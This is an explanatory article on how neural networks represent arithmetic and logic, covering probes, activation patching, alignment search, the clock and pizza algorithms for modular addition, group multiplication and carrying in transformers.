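# How neural networks represent arithmetic and logic, and how far these representations can be checked against human standards

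## What it means for a network to represent a number or an inference

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes in the rules of addition or logic. Networks trained on enough sums still answer new sums correctly, and large language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of a text, also learn arithmetic and a fair amount of deductive inference. Mechanistic interpretability studies what such networks have learned by examining their internal states as well as their answers. Arithmetic and elementary logic suit this field because people know the right answers and several methods for reaching them, so researchers have specific methods to look for inside a network.

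Researchers often claim that a model "represents" the number 36, or the fact that one sentence entails another. How strong this claim is depends on what they measured. Following one sum through a model is the easiest way to see what can be measured.

### One sum, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Given the text "36 + 59 =", a transformer has to produce "95" next. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model works with. If the model has a token for every two-digit number, these are "36", "+", "59" and "=". The model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, or list of numbers. The list has 768 numbers in BERT, a small early model, and several thousand in larger ones.

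From then on the model keeps one vector per token, the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this out as a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the embedding, Attn_k is what the attention part of layer k adds, and MLP_k is what its feed-forward part adds. Because this is plain addition, a researcher can ask what each part contributed.

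Attention moves information between tokens. The model produces its answer at the last token, "=", whose embedding contains nothing about 36 or 59, so attention has to bring in information about them. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three shorter vectors from every token's stream: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at "=" with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at "=". If the key of "59" matches the query well, the stream at "=" then contains information derived from 59.

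The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple function to each entry of the result (in the original design, negative entries become zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the stream's length. The entries between the two matrices are the neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at "=" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the model's most likely answer.

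Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, watched sums take this route through GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 44 layers and 20 billion weights. They applied the final scoring step early, to the stream at intermediate layers, to see which token was in the lead at each point. On sums that stay below 100, like 36 + 59, the model got 97% right. The correct answer came into view around layer 26 at the earliest and took the lead around layers 32 to 34. On larger sums, with results up to 520, accuracy fell to 79% and the correct answer reached the top only at the very end. The operands showed up earlier: at some layer, just after the attention step, the first operand was the leading token in 49% of the larger sums and the second in 45%. (How the model gets from 36 and 59 to 95 is a matter for the section on interventions.)

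In these results, when one operand surfaced, the other did not in 64% of cases, even though computing a sum requires both. The missing operand was presumably present in a form that early scoring can't detect, since the technique only finds what already resembles an output token.

### How the number enters

Whether a model receives 36 as one token or two depends on its tokenizer. GPT-NeoX has a token for each integer from 0 to 520. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) reports that, among open model families, Llama 3 has multi-digit tokens, while Gemma, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 have number tokens only for the ten digits. Llama 3 therefore receives "365" as one token, and Gemma receives it as three. Outsiders have to infer how Anthropic's Claude models split numbers from token counts, and the counts in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) are consistent with groups of three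 digits, starting from the left.

How a number is split into tokens changes the problem the model has to solve. A model that writes "95" digit by digit must produce the 9 first, though it depends on a carry from the units column, which the model hasn't written yet. Grouping digits in threes from the left misaligns the place values. In 1234 + 567, it splits 1234 into "123" and "4", so "567" sits opposite "123". *Tokenization counts* (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded, by adding commas to the numbers, which forces grouping from the right. Accuracy rose a good deal. The errors under the usual grouping also followed regular patterns, which suggests systematic computation on awkward input more than guessing.

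Tokenization can mislead researchers too. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), going from 9 to 10 or from 99 to 100 adds a token in Gemma and Qwen but not in Llama 3, so a jump in the internal states at those points may be partly due to the tokenizer. Studies often avoid this problem by using single-token numbers, so there is only one embedding to examine. Baeumel and colleagues stopped at 520 for this reason.

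### Readable and used

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compared what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation". In the loosest sense, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense requires that the information bear on the system's goals or be in a format the system could use, which in practice often means that a linear formula can extract it. The strictest sense requires that the system actually use the information.

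Two senses of "represent" are enough for discussing arithmetic and logic. In the weaker sense, a model represents 36 if someone can read the number from its internal state. In the stronger sense, the model's answer must also depend on that state in the way an answer should depend on 36.

The stronger sense of representation is useful for explaining a model's mistakes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists the capacity to be wrong as a requirement for representation, alongside information and use. Suppose a model answers 85 instead of 95 to 36 + 59. If part of its state normally tracks the carry, but this time indicated "no carry" and the rest of the computation relied on it, then the model misrepresented the carry, which explains the 85. Correlation alone can't support such an explanation, because it provides no standard by which the state could be wrong.

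A hypothetical network that adds two one-digit numbers shows how much the two senses can differ. Its internal state has two entries, the sum and a leftover copy of the second operand. The output step reads only the sum. For 3 + 5 the state is (8, 5), and for 4 + 2 it is (6, 2).

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from a network's internal states. It is usually linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant. Here a probe for the second operand is always correct because it can copy the second entry. A probe for the first operand is also always correct because it can subtract, as in 8 − 5 = 3 and 6 − 2 = 4. Yet no single entry holds the first operand, and the output step never computes that difference.

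Intervening on the state shows which number the network uses to produce its answer. Replacing the 5 in the first problem's state with the 2 from the second problem gives (8, 2). The probe then decodes the second operand as 2, but the network still outputs 8. Replacing the 8 with the 6 instead gives (6, 5), and the network outputs 6. The network therefore represents the sum in both senses and the second operand only in the weaker one.

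A flexible probe may do the arithmetic itself, in which case its success shows only that the quantity can be computed from the network's state. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that an unsuccessful probe is poor evidence that the information is absent, since another probe might have found it.

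### Ablation, patching and interchange

The least selective intervention is ablation, which overwrites part of the internal state with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, to see what the model can no longer do. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a more selective version that removes only what a probe has found. If the probe reads a property along the direction w, the researcher replaces the state h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, which has no component along w, and checks whether the model performs worse. Even if it doesn't, the model may still use the property, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

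Ablation is also hard to interpret when it does have an effect. A damaged answer to "36 + 59 =" may mean that the missing part carried the 59, or that it carried the fact that this is a sum at all. Activation patching controls for this by swapping in a state from a closely matched input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which for this sum would go as follows:

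1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, say "36 + 59 =" and "36 + 52 =".
2. Run the model on the second prompt and save its internal states.
3. Run it on the first prompt, but overwrite one chosen piece, such as the attention output at "=" in layer 14, with the saved version.
4. See whether the scores move from 95 towards 88, then repeat for other layers and pieces.

Baeumel and colleagues did this on GPT-NeoX with pairs such as 78 + 62 and 78 + 93. They also swapped operators. Replacing the attention output for a plus with the output for a minus at layer 14 cut the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%.

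Copying a piece from the wrong-operand run into the right one tests whether the piece is necessary, while copying from the right run into the wrong one tests whether it is sufficient. If two heads both carry the 59 and either is enough, breaking one changes nothing, and a researcher who tried only that would conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda report such backups in real models, though they usually restore only part of the lost effect (about 70% in one measurement).

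Some researchers use "interchange intervention" as another name for patching, which means copying part of a network's internal state from one run into another. The term is most useful when the researcher has a hypothesis about the network's procedure that predicts the new answer before the swap. In column addition, for example, the units produce a carry in 36 + 59 but not in 21 + 43. If some part of the state holds the carry, moving that part from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 85 instead of 95. Neither sum equals 85, so copying an answer across could not produce it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) scores a hypothesis by the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer, a measure it calls interchange intervention accuracy.

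### Finding the part to swap

Geiger and colleagues give a small example where the part of the state that represents something can't be identified with a single neuron or a group of neurons. Their network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" when the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8. The neurons' values are −0.34 and 0.94 for the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). The network gets all four possible inputs right.

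If the first neuron represents the first input, moving its value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) should flip the answer to "true". The answer doesn't flip, because the two neurons then sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. Rotating the pair back by 20 degrees makes each coordinate equal one of the inputs. Swapping values in these coordinates and then rotating forward again gives the predicted answer every time. The network therefore represents each input separately, along directions that involve both neurons.

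Distributed alignment search, the method of that paper, learns such a rotation when nobody knows it beforehand. The researcher freezes the network and chooses a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions that each variable of the hypothesised procedure may occupy. For many pairs of inputs, the method rotates both internal states, replaces the chosen coordinates of one with those of the other, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with what the procedure predicts and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. Once the rotation is learned, the chosen coordinates span the causal subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) later replaced the hand-picked number of dimensions with a learned one.

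A search this flexible might find structure that isn't there. To check this, Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks with random weights. It failed with small hidden layers, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A high score on a very large state is therefore somewhat suspect.

They also tried the method on a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "in a taxi" entails "in a car", and a negation reverses the direction. The hypothesised procedure checks whether the first word entails the second, then flips the verdict if there is a negation. In layer 9 the swaps matched this procedure 100% of the time, so it looked as if BERT represented the entailment between the words. But the swapped subspace split almost perfectly (97 to 98%) into the identity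 of one word and the identity of the other, which suggested that it stored the two words rather than the relation between them. In a second network, which had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects match in being alike or unlike, the signal for "these two are the same" did not break down into the identities of the objects.

### Three human standards

BERT's answers on that task were all correct. Whether that is good enough depends on which standard people use to judge reasoning. The standard of result requires the right answer for every input in a stated range. The standard of procedure requires a method that people recognise as valid for all cases. The standard of reasons requires that the reasons given in a model's output be the ones that produced its answer.

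A model that had stored all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would meet the standard of result on that range. It would fail the standard of procedure, because it has no method that extends to sums such as 136 + 59. A schoolchild who miscopies 59 as 58 and then adds the columns correctly uses a sound method but gets the wrong answer. Suppose the lookup model answers 95 for 36 + 59 and, when asked to explain, writes that 6 and 9 make 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1. The arithmetic is correct, but the explanation is false because the model retrieved a stored answer. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction between plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to people, and explanations that are faithful to the computation.

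The same standards apply to logic. "All whales are mammals; all mammals breathe air; therefore all whales breathe air" is valid, and a model that accepts any argument with a true-sounding conclusion will accept it. The same model will accept "All roses are flowers; some flowers fade quickly; therefore some roses fade quickly", which doesn't follow, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. On a test where the believable conclusions happen to be the valid ones, the model meets the standard of result but fails the standard of procedure. It also fails the standard of reasons if it explains that "mammals" links the two premises, because it didn't use that link. If it explains instead that it went by how believable the conclusion was, it meets the standard of reasons but still fails the standard of procedure.

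### The models in the evidence

Most of the models that researchers have examined in this way are open, have at most tens of billions of weights, and were tested on short sums that they answer in a single step. Even the language models in Zhang and McCoy (2026), *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, have only 8 to 20 billion weights. Frontier models can instead work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 produced 3,779 tokens per addition problem at its highest reasoning setting and 21 at its lowest. Most current methods for tracing a computation, however, explain the choice of one token.

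## Small networks trained on modular arithmetic and fully analysed

Researchers have come closest to explaining a whole network on modular addition, a task that a one-layer network can learn. Adding modulo n means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by n. Hours on a clock face add this way with n = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With n = 113, there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so a researcher can test a network on all of them. Each number enters as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

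### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that small networks trained on datasets of this kind sometimes generalise very late. A network would answer its training examples correctly while doing no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, it would answer the rest perfectly too. They called this delayed jump "grokking". Networks with smaller training sets needed more training to generalise.

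Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the sums modulo 113. It had memorised those sums after about 1,400 passes through the training data, but its accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes.

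Grokking depends more on the training setup than on arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) or a similar constraint, and with enough training data the delay before generalisation disappeared. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. They traced it to a mismatch between how training error and test error vary with the overall size of the weights.

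### The clock algorithm

The method that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights treats numbers as angles. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/n and n is the modulus. The network then proceeds as follows:

1. The embeddings supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for a few values of k.
2. The attention and feed-forward parts combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
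   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer c, the output step computes
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc).
   This is only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights can store.
4. The output step adds the results over all the frequencies in use, so the score of c is proportional to Σ cos(w(a+b−c)).

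A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, including zero. The score is therefore highest when c equals a + b modulo n, and the network never has to subtract n.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2, at frequency k = 1. Each step around the circle is about 51.4°, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Their cosines and sines are (−0.223, −0.975) and (−0.901, −0.434). Step 2 turns these into −0.223 and 0.975, the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is where 2 sits. The scores for all seven candidates are:

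| Frequency | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.223 | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 |
| k = 2 | −0.901 | −0.223 | 1 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
| k = 3 | 0.623 | −0.901 | 1 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.223 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With the first frequency alone, 2 scores only 0.377 higher than its neighbours 1 and 3. With all three frequencies, it scores 3.5 higher than every other candidate, because the wrong candidates that score closest to 2 are different for each frequency.

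With modulus 113, a single frequency separates the right answer from its closest rival by only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015, which a little noise would swamp. At frequency 14, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.962) but scores −0.651 at frequency 52.

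Step 2 requires multiplying a number that depends on a by one that depends on b, and most of a transformer computes weighted sums. Attention can multiply, because it weights the values it moves by match scores that themselves depend on the input. In this network, the weight that each head gave to a was close to 0.5 plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Two heads used such weights to form the products, and the other two mainly amplified the embeddings. (Language models arrange numbers in a related shape, a helix, which the section on interventions covers.)

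### Evidence for the clock

If the network stores numbers as angles, its embeddings should consist of a few waves. A Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies, confirmed this. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were appreciably present in the embeddings, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. The full clock formula explained 95% of the variation in the output scores.

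A formula can fit well without describing what the network uses, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations. Erasing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores sharply increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Erasing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the part of the scores that the clock does not explain was probably noise.

The same ablations, repeated throughout training, explain why test accuracy jumps suddenly in grokking. "Restricted loss" is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept, and "excluded loss" is its loss on the training sums when they are removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall, so the network was building the clock while its test accuracy barely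 moved. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the clock.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also used the clock, but each with its own set of three or four frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes such differences, in two-layer networks, to competition between frequencies within each neuron. The frequencies' initial strength and alignment determine which one dominates. The order of events during training seems more regular. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the last layer usually becomes visibly organised before the embeddings settle.

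A search for a few strong frequencies can also miss a clock, because the result depends on the order in which the researcher lists the numbers. Earlier work on modular multiplication had found that networks used all frequencies, with no clear sparse pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) connects multiplication to the clock through discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 5 is 3⁵, 4 is 3⁴ and 6 is 3³. To multiply 5 by 4, one can add their exponents modulo 6, which gives 3, so the answer is 3³, or 6. A network that does this has a clock for the exponents, and its waves become visible only when the researcher sorts the numbers by exponent.

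### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a modest change to a network can lead it to learn a different algorithm. They trained a standard one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, and a second network whose attention weights were held constant, so that attention could no longer multiply. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and learned the task perfectly. The standard network used the clock, which adds the two numbers' angles, while the other used a method they named the pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle.

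Modulo 7, the pairs that sum to 2 are 1 + 1, 0 + 2, 5 + 4 and 3 + 6. Their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre of the circle, some on each side of the centre. Every other answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. It needs an absolute value to treat the two sides alike, and two ordinary neurons can compute this, with one responding to positive inputs and the other to negative ones.

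The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. The midpoint lies at a distance of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| from the centre. This is 1 for 1 + 1 and 0.90 for 5 + 4, but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, because 3 and 6 are nearly opposite each other. Close to the centre all the lines crowd together and the answer is hard to pick out. The pizza's score for c is accordingly

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the clock's score times a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs.

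Zhong and colleagues used that factor to tell the algorithms apart. When they reduced the embeddings of the constant-attention (pizza) network to a single circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network failed completely at particular differences a − b. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%, since pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The standard (clock) network scored 100% with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on the difference. They also divided the variation in the correct answer's score among sums with the same difference by its overall variation. This ratio was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

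Goodness of fit was much less informative. On the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs, but the clock formula still explained 75%, which could be mistaken for decent support for the clock by someone who had not thought of the pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows the same overlap in artificial data, where the clock's waves explain 81% of the variation in a perfect pizza and the pizza's functions explain the same share of a perfect clock. This figure follows from the formulas, because the square of the average of |cos x|, divided by the average of cos² x, is 8/π², or 0.81. *Grokking Can Be Steered* therefore tests whether adding the pizza improves the fit for its own networks, which were trained on modulus 31 under several learning rules. It raised the explained variation by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for an artificial pizza, so these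 networks were not using the pizza.

When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, the networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher for wider networks. Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had embeddings arranged in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others had lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left largely unanalysed. *Beyond Neural Collapse* calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including this one. That seems too strong given these counts, even though the test for circularity was strict.

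### Rival accounts of group multiplication

The numbers in modular addition form a group, a set whose elements combine in pairs according to a few rules, with a neutral element and a way to undo every element. The 120 shuffles of five cards also form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. The order of the shuffles matters, unlike the order of numbers in addition.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn all such groups by one algorithm, which generalises the clock. It uses a representation in the mathematical sense, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by the angle wa. On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace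 (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab. For rotations it equals 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the clock's score.

Chughtai and colleagues analysed a network trained on five-card shuffles and found that two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in its scores. The sign representation records whether a shuffle amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps, and the standard representation describes each shuffle with a 4 × 4 matrix. They could recover ρ(ab), the matrix for two shuffles combined, from the neurons. Erasing the directions that held the 4 × 4 matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Networks trained on seven groups fitted the same account. Which representations a network used varied with its random starting weights, so they concluded that networks share a general method but not the particular circuits that carry it out.

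*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and found a different algorithm. A coset, in the simplest case here, is the set of all shuffles that move the card in one given place to another given place. To test whether two shuffles in a row move the card in place 5 to place 1, a neuron compares m, the place where the first shuffle puts that card, with m′, the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to place 1. The test succeeds exactly when m = m′. Places 1 to 5 are assigned the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the neuron adds the number for m′ to the negative of the number for m, so the total is zero only if the places match. This type of neuron outputs zero when the total is negative, so a second neuron with all signs reversed detects the other half of the mismatches. Twenty-five such tests, one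 for every pair of places, determine the combined shuffle without any matrix multiplication.

Almost all the neurons in 128 networks trained on five-card shuffles and 100 trained on six-card shuffles behaved as coset neurons. In 126 of the 128, removing the neurons that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged. Stander and colleagues then tested their account by altering the networks. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed the sign of one input's contribution, which should prevent the cancellation, and stayed at 100% when they reversed both, as the account predicts. The most telling change was to replace the neurons' usual activation function with an absolute value, so that each neuron could detect mismatches in both directions by itself. The loss went down without retraining, which the matrix multiplication account gives no reason to expect.

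Much of the earlier evidence is compatible with either algorithm because, apart from a constant, the functions that record which card went where span the same 16 dimensions as the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices. Erasing those dimensions would ruin either kind of network. The matrix can also be computed as a weighted sum of those functions, so recovering ρ(ab) from the neurons shows only that it is readable there, which is the weaker sense of representation. Stander and colleagues looked for the matrix multiplication itself and found none, except in the trivial case of the sign.

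*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) combines elements of both accounts. Each circuit it describes has a representation and a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For five-card shuffles, one can picture five vectors, one per card, that every shuffle rearranges. The matrices define how the vectors move, but each neuron uses only single projections of the matrices, not their full product.

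### One algorithm behind the variants

Exact cosets don't help with addition modulo 59 or 113, because these moduli are prime and the numbers don't divide into smaller repeating classes. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) use approximate cosets instead, and argue that clock, pizza and coset circuits are all versions of one procedure.

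McCracken and colleagues base their account on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number can be recovered from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the candidates to a set called a coset, and the two cosets share only one number below 91. With a prime modulus the network can still narrow down the candidates, though less cleanly. In the table for 5 + 4 modulo 7, the three highest scores belong to 1, 2 and 3 at frequency k = 1, to 2, 5 and 6 at k = 2, and to 0, 2 and 4 at k = 3. Only 2, the correct answer, is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues call each set an approximate coset because its members are close together on the circle for that frequency.

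They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ (here a number between 0 and 1) if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough, which is consistent with the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found. Across a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically with the modulus in clock networks, pizza networks and plain feed-forward networks. Replacing each first-layer neuron with a simple wave generally left accuracy intact. When the modulus was 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to use the corresponding frequencies.

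How far this resolves the disagreement depends on how detailed a description of the procedure one needs. McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits compute their features in very different ways. Approximate cosets may be enough to establish whether networks converge on a common strategy, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing whether it is a clock or a pizza. The extension to other groups is also largely conjecture, because it rests on Stander and colleagues' results for shuffles, and McCracken and colleagues tested no groups in between. They also cannot explain why a plain one-layer network without trainable embeddings learns about n/2 frequencies, while adding embeddings or another layer reduces this to a handful.

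The most useful evidence in these disputes came from experiments where the rival accounts predict different results, such as whether accuracy depends on a − b, or whether the loss falls when neurons compute absolute values. Perfect accuracy can't distinguish between algorithms that all solve the task, and neither can high explained variation or successful ablations if the algorithms share most of their functions. Researchers can't run the decisive experiment until someone has thought of the rival account, and even for one-layer networks that took other researchers months of further work.

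### Carrying in ordinary addition

Adding long numbers column by column means adding modulo 10 in each column and carrying between columns. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, analysed a small transformer trained on such sums. The model handled the digits in parallel streams, used different subroutines for different positions, and did each calculation just before it needed the result. Ablations supported the roles Quirke and Barez assigned to the model's parts. The model did poorly on one rare type of sum.

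*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that early models got long chains of carries wrong. In 44,445 + 55,555, the units add up to 10 and every other column adds up to 9, so a carry from the units passes through every column to give 100,000. If the digits are random, a carry from the units passes through four columns that each add up to 9 in only about one five-digit sum in 22,000 (0.45 × 0.1⁴). A model could get every such sum wrong and still score above 99.99% on a random test. It would nearly meet a standard based on correct answers without having a method that works for all sums.

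*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* addresses this by adding many such cases to the training data. It describes 46 transformers with two or three layers, trained on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, many of which were more than 99.999% accurate. The models write the answer from left to right, so they have to work out the carries in advance. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more sends a carry, one that sums to 8 or less doesn't, and one that sums to 9 sends a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. The models work out which case applies to each column, then combine the results across several columns. Interventions on the models supported this account. All the accurate models had the same basic circuit, but the heads that did a given job varied between models.

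Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similarly clear split between the layers of two-layer models that process all positions at once. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. In the second layer, attention determines which columns receive a carry, and the feed-forward part then adds it. Small models that generate text from left to right worked the same way, but the evidence for three language models with 7 billion weights each was only suggestive.

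Multiplication is harder because its carries can be much larger than one and depend on many pairs of digits. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites earlier work in which small transformers learned these carries last and least reliably. It trains small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers in a single step and attributes their success with the carries to separators.

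## Probes: what can be read from number representations in language models

Language models are too large for the complete analysis that worked on one-layer networks, so much research on how they store numbers relies on probes. A probe tests whether information can be read from a model's activations, not whether the model uses it. Different probes have found numbers represented on a logarithmic scale, as a circle for each decimal digit, and as a set of waves. A single vector can hold all three, although some papers present them as rival answers.

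### A rough magnitude

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave addition questions to two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, with operands of 2 to 10 digits. At every layer, they took the internal state at the last digit of an operand and fitted a linear regression to predict the operand's base-2 logarithm. They used logarithms because the numbers ranged from tens to billions, which would have made a regression on the raw values unstable. "Linearly" in their title therefore means that a linear function of the internal state predicts the logarithm, not that the models space numbers evenly.

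The probe's predictions correlated very closely with the true values, but at every layer they came within 1% of the true number less than half the time. A 1% error on five billion is 50 million, so this representation is too imprecise for exact addition. Using a small neural network as the probe gave no clear improvement. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe gave similar predictions for all numbers of the same length, so the state there mostly reflected how many digits a number had. The predictions were best around layer 10 and became noisier in late layers.

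Because Zhu and colleagues only probed for logarithms, their results can't show whether a logarithmic scale fits better than an even one. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the two by measuring the distances between the internal states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, differences between logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, while plain differences explained 14% to 32%. Cacioli cites Zhu and colleagues as having found an even scale, which misreads their method. Cacioli's proposed way to reconcile the two findings is still useful, because a logarithmic scale looks almost even over a short range. The logarithmic midpoint of 50 and 60 is 54.8, close to the even midpoint of 55, whereas the logarithmic midpoint of 1 and 1,000 is about 32, far from the even midpoint of about 500.

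Cacioli's set of numbers would have hidden any code for the last digit, though, because 16 of its 17 numbers from 10 upwards end in 0 and the other is 15.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes that models make. When Llama 3 8B got a sum of seven numbers wrong, it was usually off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, and often not the last one. A model that worked only with rough magnitudes should miss by small amounts instead. (The similarity judgments of language models also mix numbers with strings of digits, which the section on human number sense covers.)

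Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit position. Each probe computes two weighted sums of the model's internal state and is trained to bring them close to the point (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)), where t is the digit in that position. A 2 should land at 72° on the circle and a 7 at 252°, so the angle gives the digit. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The probes got every digit right for an average of 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, across all but the earliest layers. The Llama 3 result is more surprising because its tokenizer doesn't split numbers below 1,000 into digits.

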